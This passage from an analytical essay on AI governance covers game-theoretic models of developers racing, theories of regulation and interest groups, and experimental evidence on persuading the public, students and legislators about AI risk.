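A united industry can win even a public fight. In *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (2021), Culpepper describes how Swiss business associations defeated an inheritance tax in a vote after presenting it as a threat to small and medium-sized companies. Swiss business lost other votes, on immigration and executive pay. Divisions between firms can matter as much as public attention. After the financial crisis, large British banks stopped defending their common interests once they realised that the government was going to impose structural reforms, and each concentrated on its own problems. Disagreement among AI developers about what the law should require might give legislators a similar opening.

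Culpepper adds that salience evens the contest only when people get the same news. In *Quiet Politics and the Power of Business*, their introduction to a collection of articles on his theory, Morgan and Ibsen (2021) also stress that people create a subject's salience, so it is not fixed. Campaigners can therefore try to raise it, and companies can try to lower it.

### Why persuaded firms may still race

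Suppose public persuasion leads the managers of two frontier AI developers to prefer a slower pace. They might still race, because each firm could do better by racing whatever the other does. Consider a simple game in which each firm's payoff combines profit with the value its managers place on safety. If both firms restrain themselves, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0.

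Racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. It gives a firm 5 instead of 3 if the rival restrains itself, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both firms therefore race and get 1 each, although both would get 3 if both restrained themselves. Game theorists call this a prisoners' dilemma. It can happen even when the managers are neither ignorant nor greedy, and explaining the game to them does not change the outcome.

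Now suppose that critics, customers and employees impose a reputational cost, *c*, on any firm that races. The table gives one firm's payoffs.

| | Rival restrains itself | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Firm restrains itself | 3 | 0 |
| Firm races | 5 − *c* | 1 − *c* |

If *c* is below 1, racing is still the dominant choice, meaning it is better whatever the rival does. If *c* is between 1 and 2, a firm does better to race if its rival holds back and to hold back if its rival races. The game then has two pure equilibria, which are pairs of definite choices that neither firm would gain by changing alone. In each, one firm races and the other doesn't. If *c* is 1.5, for example, the racer gets 3.5 and its rival gets 0. Restraint is dominant only when *c* exceeds 2.

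The middle range is a serious problem for the view that voluntary restraint is enough. Critics who impose a penalty of 1.5 change one company's behaviour, and they may reasonably regard that as progress. But they have not removed the danger if a single racing developer could cause a catastrophe, as Amodei's warning about one company backing out suggests.

Fear of catastrophe changes the game differently. Leaving reputation aside, suppose both firms' managers become convinced that racing endangers everyone, even if only one firm does it, and so value every outcome in which either firm races at 3 less than before. If its rival holds back, a firm now gets 2 by racing and 3 by holding back, so it prefers to hold back. But if its rival races, the firm gets −2 by racing and −3 by holding back, so it races too. Persuasion has made each firm willing to stop only if the other does. Outside monitoring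 and an enforceable rule could give each firm that assurance. OpenAI complained that its pause put it at a disadvantage and then called for common standards, which is consistent with this version of the game.

Firms also deal with each other repeatedly. Michael Taylor, in *Introduction to The Possibility of Cooperation*, contrasts Thomas Hobbes, who in effect analysed a single round of the prisoners' dilemma, with David Hume, who took account of future benefits. Under the original payoffs, if each firm restrains itself until the other races and then races for ever, a firm that races first gets 5 once and 1 in every later round. If it keeps restraining itself, it gets 3 each round. Restraint is therefore in a firm's interest as long as it values each round at least half as much as the one before.

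Restraint can therefore last without a law, and this is probably the best theoretical case for voluntary commitments between companies. But each company must be able to see whether the others are keeping to the arrangement, which is difficult when they train models in private. Each must also care how its rivals will respond later, and a developer that expects one model to give it a permanent lead has little reason to fear their response.

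### Reputation and fines

A legal fine can work the same way as reputation in this game. A firm's expected fine is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, so a fine of 10 with a one-in-four chance of payment has an expected cost of 2.5. If the firms care only about average payoffs, this has the same effect as a reputational loss of 2.5 and makes restraint the dominant strategy.

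A loss of reputation may deter racing less reliably than a fine. Reputational pressure depends on whether outsiders discover what a company has done, care about it and can punish the company for it. Their interest may fade within months, as Downs would have expected. Blame may also shrink when every firm deserves it, which is when pressure is most needed. Suppose a firm loses 2.5 in reputation if it races alone, but only 0.5 if its rival races too. A firm that expects its rival to race will then get 0.5 by racing and 0 by holding back, so it races. A statute can impose the same fine on each company however many break the rule.

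A legislature can also raise the penalty for racing as the payoff grows. If the payoff to a lone racer rises from 5 to 50, the penalty has to exceed 47 before restraint becomes the dominant strategy. Critics cannot make a scandal ten or twenty times more damaging at will, but legislators can tie a fine to a company's revenue or let a regulator stop a training run.

Even so, a fine is not a reliable deterrent by itself. If the chance of paying falls from one in four to one in twenty, the expected cost of the same fine falls from 2.5 to 0.5, and both firms race again. A regulator with too few technical staff may miss violations, and an industry with the influence Stigler described may help write a rule so lenient that it is hard to break. Bad publicity can harm a firm sooner than a court can, and it does not require the same standard of proof. A legal penalty works better than publicity only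 if the regulator can find violations and is independent enough to punish them.

### How weak interests win

Olson's and Stigler's theories, read strictly, can't easily explain why governments ever pass costly rules that an industry opposes. James Q. Wilson, an American political scientist, thought this kind of theory was misguided as a general account. According to the website Contemporary Thinkers, he sent students to study how government agencies set and enforced standards in the late 1970s, and edited the results as *The Politics of Regulation* (1980).

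Wilson classified policies by who pays and who benefits. Stanford University's *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples* sets out the four combinations:

- Interest group politics, where a few pay and a few benefit, as in telecommunications.
- Client politics, where many pay and a few benefit, as with spending on rivers and harbours.
- Majoritarian politics, where many pay and many benefit, as with increases in welfare.
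- Entrepreneurial politics, where a few pay and many benefit, as when a government closes a tax loophole.

Stigler's theory works best for client politics. The rule that costs five firms $200 million each is an example of entrepreneurial politics, as most rules for frontier developers would be. Such rules can pass if a skilled individual does the organising that the public will not do for itself, usually by exposing a scandal or using a crisis to put the industry on the defensive. Ralph Nader attacked carmakers' safety record in a book in 1965, and Congress passed a car safety law the following year. Wilson's entrepreneur resembles Kingdon's, who exploits policy windows, but Wilson explains why an entrepreneur is especially necessary when the costs fall on a few firms.

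This departs less from Olson than it first appears to. A senator who leads a popular campaign may win votes, and an author may win fame, so neither depends on a $3.33 share of the benefits. Millions of people need only approve, which takes almost no effort. Entrepreneurial politics still depends on the right person and a suitable scandal.

In *Strength in Numbers*, Gunnar Trumbull (2012) disagrees with Olson more directly. He argues that the usual view of consumers as too scattered to influence policy is wrong about both history and the logic of representation, and that such weak interests "quite often emerge the victors". In his account, their main difficulty is convincing legislators that their aims are more legitimate than the industry's, rather than getting organised. They do this through what he calls legitimacy coalitions, in which activists join with regulators or parts of industry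 around a story about the public interest, such as protection from harm. His cases include farm policy in Europe and drug policy in the United States, where he finds that industry had less power than people commonly suppose.

These cases are evidence that diffuse interests can win, but not of how often they do. They are weaker evidence about a public that faces a united industry, because the winning coalitions included allies with power or money of their own. Peltzman also uses American drug regulation as an example of rules that favour large companies. The rules could have served both the public and those companies if patients got safer drugs and established manufacturers got fewer competitors.

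Persuasion has a larger role in AI governance under Trumbull's theory than under Olson's. A book or an open letter could help establish that limiting what companies build is legitimate, even if it never leads to street protests. Campaigners would also do well to seek allies among insurers, companies that AI agents have attacked, and developers willing to accept stricter rules.

### Evidence that could separate the theories

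A law that follows a scandal fits both kinds of theory, because the public has learned about a danger and legislators have a new reason to fear voters. Periods with less public attention are more useful for telling the theories apart. If officials adopt rules that are costly to developers after hearing from experts, while few voters are watching and the industry is opposed, that would favour Haas and other theorists who emphasise understanding. If such rules appear only when the public is paying close attention or large firms want them, Culpepper and Stigler have the better explanation.

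Researchers can also study cases in which most citizens want one policy and organised interests want another, and count how often each side gets its way, as Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page did for the United States. The content of the winning laws matters too, since a law can poll well while exempting the companies it appears to restrain.

Company conduct would offer a separate test if several developers made the same safety promise and only one of two governments then made it compulsory. If compliance differs between the two places, the law is probably the reason. Similar compliance would be harder to interpret, because a company may follow the stricter rule everywhere to avoid running two systems.

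The best evidence for the voluntary reading would be a company that kept an expensive promise after a rival had broken the same one, when public attention had moved elsewhere and no law was expected. Promises that cost little to keep are much weaker evidence, since a company would have reason to keep them whichever family of theories is right.

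## Experiments on messages and schooling

Researchers can test the first steps by which a message might change an institution. They choose at random who sees the message, then compare those people with others who didn't. Since 2024 several teams have done this with warnings about AI. Most measured beliefs and a few measured small actions such as signing a petition, but none tested whether a message changed a law or a company's conduct. Some of the researchers also campaign on AI, so they have a stake in which message wins.

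### Whether extinction warnings crowd out nearer harms

Critics of existential-risk campaigns often argue that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists from the University of Zurich, tested this "distraction hypothesis" in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They recruited 10,800 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and ran three experiments between February and June 2024. The first included 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

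All participants except a control group read five headlines with short introductions. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another about its immediate harms, and a third about its benefits. To keep the writing consistent, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely it was to happen, or how serious it would be.

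The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third, or 7% and 6% of the scale's range. The table gives the effect of the same headlines on views of immediate harms. The adjusted *p*-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested.

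| What participants rated about immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Their likelihood | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Their likelihood | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
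| Their impact | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Their impact | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven estimates are positive, so the extinction headlines may have made people slightly more worried about immediate harms. The one negative estimate narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual 0.05 level, and the third experiment did not reproduce it. Participants in that experiment also thought AI was more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

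This is good evidence that a reader can worry about both kinds of harm after a single sitting. But the distraction argument is often about institutions. If a ministry has ten AI specialists and assigns eight to catastrophic risk, only two are left to work on discrimination, however much voters worry about both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, and leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulatory attention.

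*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers whether talk of extinction distracts from AI's immediate harms in politics. It concludes that this claim is largely unsupported, because attention to those harms has held steady or grown alongside such talk. This is weaker evidence than an experiment would provide, since attention to immediate harms might have grown faster without talk of extinction.

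### Which harms people say they would act on

Even if the two kinds of warning don't compete, a campaign still has to decide which to lead with. In October 2025, the Seismic Foundation tested messages on 1,063 Americans, who found those about jobs and children more compelling than those about existential risk. Trippenbach and colleagues had written 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages drawn at random and picked the most and least compelling, a method called maximum difference scaling.

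Forced choices distinguish between messages better than ratings do, because respondents can't call every message excellent. But the scores are only relative. If the best message would lead 12% of readers to contact their representative, the ranking would be the same whether the worst would lead 11% or 1% to do so. The test also didn't include a group that saw no messages, and respondents said what would make them act but weren't given anything to do.

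Some details also complicate the headline result. The paper's abstract ranks existential risk last in every demographic group, but its fuller account ranks the theme fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. One poorly received message about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health, which suggests that three messages are a small sample of what a campaigner could say on a subject. Jobs ranked first, but people in the foundation's focus groups rarely connected their own employment with political action and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

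The authors campaign on AI and wrote the competing messages themselves. They kept the messages similar in length, but nobody can fully standardise how vivid a message is.

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, ran a larger trial in March 2026. It randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different AI harms and measured their willingness to act. On its index, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action, although angry participants may have been more willing to act before they read anything.

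The index compares harms with one another, so a score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of people would act. The trial's petition comes closer to measuring real behaviour than Seismic's test does. Overall, a quarter of participants signed it, but working out how many signatures the reading produced would require the signing rate among similar people who had read nothing about AI.

Social Change Lab also wants a movement to grow. In a funding proposal on the donation website Manifund, it said it aimed to provide evidence that AI safety campaigners and funders could "use immediately", and it planned to advise at least two advocacy groups. It had already offered its findings to "a future AI safety movement" in an article for Waging Nonviolence (2025). This aim gives it good reason to find out what works, but also some reason to prefer a clear recommendation to an uncertain one. It acknowledged in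 the proposal that messages which succeed in a controlled setting might not mobilise anyone outside it.

Both advocacy groups found that extinction was a weak theme, though they worked in different countries and used different methods. Their results on jobs differed, and Seismic did not test environmental harms. An online experiment by Brodeur and colleagues, published in November 2025, gives some independent support for the environmental theme. Negative messages about AI's energy use increased support for regulation and reduced support for subsidies, and it made little difference whether a scientist or a journalist delivered them.

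People are not always good judges of what will persuade them. Ganga Shreedhar of the London School of Economics (LSE) ran a field trial with the climate group Extinction Rebellion that reached more than 350,000 Facebook users, according to LSE. Focus groups had said they preferred polite requests, but LSE reports that advertisements urging people to act did better. Seismic's ranking could be wrong for the same reason, since it also relied on people's judgement of what would persuade them.

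Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the poor performance of extinction messages partly to distance, since nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether making a remote risk feel personal changes people's views on policy. Participants wrote stories about their own lives with the help of an AI system. In the stories from one experiment, with 1,007 people, cuts to scientific training had delayed a medical appointment by 14 months. In those from the other, with 894 people, a cyberattack had disabled satellites.

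Compared with people who read an expert's story on the same topic, the writers felt closer to the risk by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers vary). Their support for protecting satellites rose by 0.54 standard deviations, but their support for science funding rose by only 0.16. Compared with people who had used the system to write about something unrelated, the effect on science funding was 0.10 standard deviations and could have been chance. The effects were generally larger among people who knew less about the subject. If this carries over to AI, a good writer could make extinction feel less remote, but readers might not change their minds about what governments should do.

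### What one talk at Harvard changed

In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at a March 2026 Harvard event on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book and is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising common counterarguments, before the audience asked questions. The study's two authors were therefore the event's speaker and moderator.

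Before and after the event, the audience estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment if its developers proceeded largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people whose answers the authors could match, the median rose from 50% to 70%. Respondents chose from seven ranges and these figures are midpoints, so the increase represents a move of only one range, from 40–60% to 60–80%.

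The average answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people gave a higher answer after the event, six gave a lower one and 54 gave the same one. A few people near the middle of the distribution can shift a median by a whole range even when most of the audience doesn't change its answer.

Newcomers were the most likely to change their estimates. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the arguments before, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. This pattern is plausible because newcomers had more to learn, but the groups are very small.

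The survey had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of answering the same question twice in a room where a speaker had just urged a high answer. Of the 129 people who completed the first survey, 40 could not be matched to a second one, so the results would miss anyone who left early or unimpressed. The audience was also unusual, with 93% agreeing beforehand that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Another team asked AI researchers a similar question about extinction in 2023, and the median answer was 5%.

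The event probably made some already concerned people more concerned, at least for that evening. The survey asked about priorities in general but not about any particular law, and nobody followed up with the audience.

### Why belief and action diverge

Changing someone's opinion of a cause is a rather different task from getting them to act on it. The best recent evidence comes from *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (2026), by Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and several universities. They used chatbots to persuade people in Britain to sign real petitions on subjects such as child poverty, tree protection and nuclear disarmament. Only one petition, against facial recognition, had much to do with AI.

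Two experiments, with 8,000 participants in September 2025 and 9,950 in March 2026, tested whether a chatbot could persuade people to sign a petition. Each participant had a short conversation with a chatbot, which argued for the petition or, in the control group, discussed a neutral topic such as recycling. To sign, participants then had to enter a name and email address on a separate website. The persuasive conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first, they also raised the average donation to the organisation behind the petition by 8 pence. In the second, they raised the share of participants who directed a small donation to it by 6.1 percentage points.

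Hackenburg and colleagues then tested whether the approaches that shifted opinion most also produced the most signatures, as would be expected if people acted because their minds had changed. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of chatbot and conversation type in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Neither correlation was statistically distinguishable from zero.

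These correlations are imprecise because they rest on only 15 and eight points. By a standard approximation that treats the points as independent, the first result is compatible with a true correlation from about −0.5 to 0.5, and the second with one from about −0.6 to 0.8. The strategies also produced fairly similar numbers of signatures, which makes any correlation harder to detect. The results therefore do not show that attitudes have no bearing on behaviour.

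The second experiment's direct comparison of the strategies is more informative. Facts about the issue changed opinions the most but raised signing the least, by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and letting the chatbot combine all the techniques raised it by 23.7. People who said they had learned a lot from the conversation changed their attitudes more but were no more likely to sign.

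The reason may be that the two effects happen to different people. In an exploratory analysis, Hackenburg and colleagues found that attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while signing rose mainly among those who had. For example, someone who opposes a petition might move from 2 to 4 on a seven-point scale of support after hearing the evidence, but still have no wish to sign. Someone already at 6 who had never got round to acting might sign because the conversation gave her an occasion to, without changing her opinion.

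Surveys already find broad support for regulating AI in Britain and the United States, so campaigners may gain more by giving existing supporters something to do than by converting sceptics. A book that explains the danger without asking readers to act could change many beliefs but produce few letters to legislators. The experiments didn't test demanding commitments, though. Signing takes a minute, and the researchers had paid participants to have the conversation. Olson's problem of citizens leaving the work to others is much worse for a campaign that needs people to give up evenings and weekends.

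### How far a message spreads and how long it lasts

A message shifts national opinion less than it shifts opinion in an experiment if only part of the public sees it. Suppose a campaign reaches 20% of adults and raises support for a law by 5 percentage points among them. National support then rises by 1 point (0.20 × 5). In the United States, which has roughly 260 million adults, that is about 2.6 million people, enough that it could matter in a close vote. A poll of a thousand people, with a margin of error of about 3 points, would probably not detect the change.

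Reaching more people may therefore help a campaign more than improving its message. A message half as persuasive, moving support by 2.5 points, would have twice the national effect if it reached 80% of adults. Hackenburg and colleagues likewise suspect that the main obstacle to AI persuasion is getting people to engage.

The 1-point gain also depends on the effect being permanent and nobody countering the message. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier set of experiments, Hackenburg and another group of colleagues questioned some participants again after a month and found that 36% to 42% of the initial effect remained. If 40% of the effect remains in the example, the national gain falls to 0.4 points, or about a million adults. An opponent's advertisements could reduce it further.

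How long the effects of persuasion last varies a good deal with the method. Alan Gerber and colleagues randomised the timing and volume of television advertising during the 2006 campaign for governor of Texas. In *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (2011), they reported strong effects on voting preferences that soon faded. By contrast, David Broockman and Joshua Kalla found in *Durably Reducing Transphobia* (2016) that a doorstep conversation of about ten minutes could reduce prejudice for at least three months. Thomas Costello and colleagues found in *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (2024) that talking to a chatbot reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20%, with no sign of decay after two months. The effects of conversations may last longer because people have to think through their own objections.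 But conversations are harder to provide to millions of people, at least when the persuader is human.

Evidence on how long messages affect views on AI policy covers only days. Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv hired more than 1,500 workers and randomly gave them either a human manager or an algorithm that assigned their tasks. According to King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026), working for the algorithm affected their job satisfaction and performance but not their views on whether governments should use AI in policing, welfare or education. Reading expert commentary did change those views, and the change was still measurable days later. Sceptics became more favourable after reading about AI's accuracy and consistency, while information about racial bias reduced support.

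People changed their policy preferences even when the information contradicted what they already thought, which is encouraging for public education. The results are less encouraging for anyone who expects people to learn from living with AI. But information shifted those preferences in both directions, so an industry campaign about the benefits of AI could undo what a safety campaign had achieved.

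### What schooling does to political views

Schools reach nearly everyone in a generation and keep their attention for years, so they avoid the main weaknesses of a message campaign. Researchers can't easily assign children to more or less schooling at random, but changes in the law sometimes create a similar comparison. When a country raises its school-leaving age, people born just before the cut-off can leave earlier than people born just after it, but the two groups are otherwise much alike.

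Noam Angrist and colleagues used such laws from across Europe in *Human Capital and Climate Change* (2023). They estimated that an extra year of education increased belief in climate change, environmentally friendly behaviour and support for most climate policies, and raised voting for green parties by about 35%. That increase is relative, so if 6% would otherwise have voted green, about 8% would do so. Even so, a vote is more consequential than a petition signature, and the effect lasted into adulthood.

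The estimate is for a year of schooling, whatever the lessons contained. More education also tends to change people's income, jobs and friends, any of which might affect how they vote. The estimate is therefore weak evidence that a course on AI risk would change votes.

Between 2004 and 2010, China's government introduced new politics textbooks for senior high schools, province by province. In *Curriculum and Ideology* (2017), Davide Cantoni and colleagues surveyed students at Peking University and compared those who had studied the new books with those who had started school just too early to use them. The new curriculum made students more favourable towards China's system of government, changed their views on democracy and made them more sceptical of free markets, largely as the government had intended. The evidence on students' behaviour was mixed, much as in the petition experiments.

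Students at an elite university are not typical of their generation, but one might expect them to be harder to persuade than most. So the study is fairly strong evidence that lessons can change political attitudes. It also shows that a curriculum can teach people to trust an institution as easily as to question it. A government that hopes to win an AI race could use lessons in the same way to promote enthusiasm for the technology.

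In both cases, the state used binding authority over pupils. A law kept them at school in one case, and a ministry replaced their textbooks in the other. Campaigners who want schools to teach AI risk would usually have to persuade an education authority first. They would also have to wait for pupils to grow old enough to vote. The first 14-year-olds to take a course introduced in 2027 would reach a voting age of 18 in 2031.

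### Whether knowledge divides people

More knowledge doesn't always bring people closer to agreement. *The Polarizing Impact of Science Literacy and Numeracy on Perceived Climate Change Risks* (2012), by Dan Kahan and colleagues, reports a survey of 1,540 American adults that tested their knowledge of science and skill with numbers, and asked how serious a risk climate change was. People with high scores were the most divided, though they should have agreed more if ignorance caused the disagreement. Higher scores went with slightly greater concern among people with egalitarian values, and with less concern among people with hierarchical and individualist values.

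Kahan's explanation resembles Olson's account of the citizen who stays at home. One person's opinion about the climate has almost no effect on the climate, but holding the wrong opinion can lose that person friends. People therefore have more reason to agree with their group than to be right, and those who are better at reasoning are better at defending what the group believes. If Kahan is correct, AI courses could widen disagreement once opinions about AI become a sign of party loyalty.

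Later research has limited this conclusion. Caitlin Drummond and Baruch Fischhoff examined six topics in *Individuals with Greater Science Literacy and Education Have More Polarized Beliefs on Controversial Science Topics* (2017). They found the same pattern for climate change, human evolution, stem cell research and the Big Bang, but little evidence of political or religious division over nanotechnology and genetically modified food. Knowledge seems to divide people once a topic has become part of a political or religious identity, which may not yet have happened with a new technology.

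Kahan's survey also did not test what happens when someone learns, because it compared people who already knew more with people who knew less at a single point in time. Michael Ranney and Dav Clark tested this in *Climate Change Conceptual Change* (2016) by giving people a short explanation of how greenhouse gases trap heat. They found that both conservatives and liberals became more accepting of human-caused warming. James Druckman and Mary McGrath raised a different objection in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning in Climate Change Preference Formation* (2019). They argued that people may sincerely want accurate beliefs but trust different sources, which would produce much the same data as group loyalty. If so, a campaign would do better to find speakers whom sceptical audiences trust than to assume those audiences can't be reached.

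AI may still resemble nanotechnology more than climate change. The opinion changes Margalit and Raviv observed did not follow party lines, and Margalit sees an opportunity, "perhaps only a temporary one", to build a coalition across the political spectrum. If Kahan is right about the mechanism, public education will work better before the parties take opposite sides on AI than afterwards.

### AI literacy and Article 4

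Most AI education shares only some of the aims of risk campaigners. Duri Long and Brian Magerko's *What is AI Literacy?* (2020) gives an influential definition of AI literacy as the ability to evaluate AI critically, communicate and collaborate with it, and use it as a tool. *Elements of AI*, a free online course from the University of Helsinki and its partners, explains subjects such as machine learning and neural networks and discusses their effects on society. The draft framework for schools that the European Commission and the OECD published in 2025 covers engaging with AI, creating with it, managing it and designing it. A pupil could learn all of this without considering whether a government should be able to stop a training run.

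Even a brief lesson can make people less easily persuaded by a chatbot. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, warned some of their 3,208 American participants that chatbots can be instructed to persuade and may present information selectively. All participants then discussed housing policy or another political subject with a chatbot that tried to change their minds. In the control group, opinions moved about 8 points on a 100-point scale in the direction the chatbot argued for. The warning reduced this shift by 48%, without significantly reducing trust in generative AI overall. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

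A public that resists manipulation by chatbots would be valuable in itself, and might judge AI policy more independently. But Orchinik and Rand did not ask whether the warning changed what people wanted governments to do about AI. The warning might also make people more resistant to a safety group's chatbot. Orchinik and Rand leave that possibility for future work when they mention persuasion for good causes.

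The surveys that relate knowledge of AI to opinions about it have mixed results. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe's *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019) found more support for developing AI among people with experience of computer science or programming. Stephanie Tully and colleagues, in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (2025), found that people who understood AI less were more willing to use it, apparently because it seemed magical to them. Both findings may be right, because wanting to use a technology is different from wanting companies to develop it freely. Neither shows how a course would affect opinions, because people who choose to study computing probably liked the technology already.

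Article 4 of the European Union's AI Act has applied since February 2025. In its original form, it required companies that supply or use AI systems to ensure, "to their best extent", that staff who work with those systems have enough AI literacy. The Act defines AI literacy to include awareness of AI's opportunities, risks and possible harms. The article set no syllabus or exam, and left employers to match the training to their staff's experience and the way they used AI. For example, a bank might teach its loan officers to question an automated credit score. The article did not require anyone to teach the general public or to discuss existential risk.

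The duty was also only weakly binding. The Act's list of fines for companies did not name Article 4, so any penalty depended on national law. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed lifting the duty from companies as part of a wider package of amendments, the digital omnibus. The Commission and member states would instead encourage companies to train their staff. The original wording may therefore overstate what companies now have to do.

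No published trial appears to have randomly assigned people to an AI literacy course and later compared their views on regulation. Workplace training would make such a trial fairly easy. An employer could train a random half of its staff in March, survey everyone in May, and train the rest in June. The survey would have to cover what staff want from legislators as well as whether they can spot a chatbot's mistakes, since the training could easily improve that skill without affecting their views on regulation.

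## What persuades officials

Persuading officials may be a shorter route to reform than persuading the public, because officials have powers that the public lacks. But a legislator may open an email and refuse a meeting, or grant a meeting and still vote against the bill. Researchers have run randomised experiments on emails, meetings, votes and policy adoption. The main experiment about AI policy measured only whether officials engaged with an email.

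### Opening the email

In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff, two political scientists at Purdue University, worked with an AI think tank to email about 7,300 American state legislators (*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, 2023). Some emails told a story, others gave expert information, and a control group received only a description of the think tank. One story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error. Some emails stressed economic and technological competition, and others stressed ethics. Recipients could also sign up for a webinar.

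Stories raised engagement by 34% relative to the control group, and expert information raised it by 28%. Legislators counted as engaged if they clicked on a link, registered for the webinar or attended it. Ethical messages worked as well as economic ones. *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) reports that this was true in both parties. Legislators in states without AI laws were more likely to respond, as were those in legislatures with plenty of staff and resources, which probably needed the help least.

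Other trials also suggest that stories help. *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention* describes five randomised trials, the largest with 11,212 emails. In these trials, a Penn State team emailed policymakers about substance use, a subject they already worked on. Officials might be harder to persuade about an unfamiliar danger than about a cause they have already taken up.

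Many officials never open the messages sent to them. In the summer of 2020, researchers sent five emails summarising pandemic research to about 3,000 state legislators who worked on health and family issues. According to COMPASS's *Which state policymakers are reading your science communication emails, really?*, 46% of the legislators opened none of the emails.

### Getting a meeting

In the summer of 2013, CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group, asked 191 US representatives to meet some of the group's members about a bill to ban a chemical. Everyone due to attend had donated to political campaigns. In *Congressional Officials Grant Access to Individuals Because They Have Contributed to Campaigns*, Kalla and Broockman randomly varied whether the request called the attendees "local campaign donors" or "local constituents".

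The supposed donors met the member of Congress or the chief of staff in 12.5% of cases, and the supposed constituents in 2.4%. That is about eight offices out of 64 and three out of 127, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but chance alone would rarely produce one so large. The supposed donors were not clearly more likely to get a meeting of any kind (48.5% against 43.4%), so their advantage was mostly in meeting more senior people.

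Kalla and Broockman leave open whether this access changes policy. But the access complicates Culpepper's distinction between lobbying and campaign donations, because a donation may help a lobbyist reach the decision-maker. A wealthy supporter of AI safety could benefit in the same way as a technology executive, while a volunteer with no record of donating would more often meet a junior staff member.

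### Changing a vote

Legislators may vote against their constituents' wishes because they don't know what those wishes are. In 2008, Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans about the governor's spending proposals for a special session of the state legislature. They sent a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote in line with local opinion.

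Legislators in the experiment learned what their voters thought, and did not need to be convinced that the proposals were good or bad. A campaign with strong local polling on AI could therefore win votes from legislators who doubt its arguments. But polling can also show a sympathetic legislator that constituents oppose a bill.

The original estimate comes from a small legislature. In 2014, Alexander Coppock concluded that the information had also spread among like-minded legislators, and that this nearly doubled the total effect. He withdrew that conclusion in *Information Spillovers* (Coppock, 2016) because a coding error had made all legislators appear equally close in ideology. The correction doesn't change the estimate of the direct effect, but campaigners can't assume that legislators they brief will pass the information on.

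Legislators also don't always want to know what their voters think. In two experiments reported in *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, Kalla and Porter (2021) invited 2,346 legislators to look at data on their constituents' opinions. Poliscidata, a website for students of political statistics, reports that only 11% looked in the first experiment and 2.3% in the second, and that those who looked became no more accurate about those opinions. Perhaps the New Mexico results were more useful because they concerned decisions the legislators were about to make, whereas Kalla and Porter asked busy people to explore a dashboard.

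Constituents can also contact legislators directly. *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (Bergan 2015) describes an experiment Bergan ran with Rick Cole in Michigan. Legislators who received at least one call asking them to support a certain bill were more likely to support it, regardless of their party or how safe their seat was. The working paper estimated the increase at about 12 percentage points, according to Washington Monthly. If the effect were the same for every legislator, that would add about 12 votes in a 100-member chamber, enough to pass many bills that narrowly fail.

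Bergan says that contact from constituents also had a large effect in an earlier experiment in New Hampshire, which used emails about a bill to restrict smoking. Neither bill was a national controversy. There is much less evidence that such contact can change votes on a subject as prominent as Brexit, where legislators have usually taken a public position and their parties press them to keep to it.

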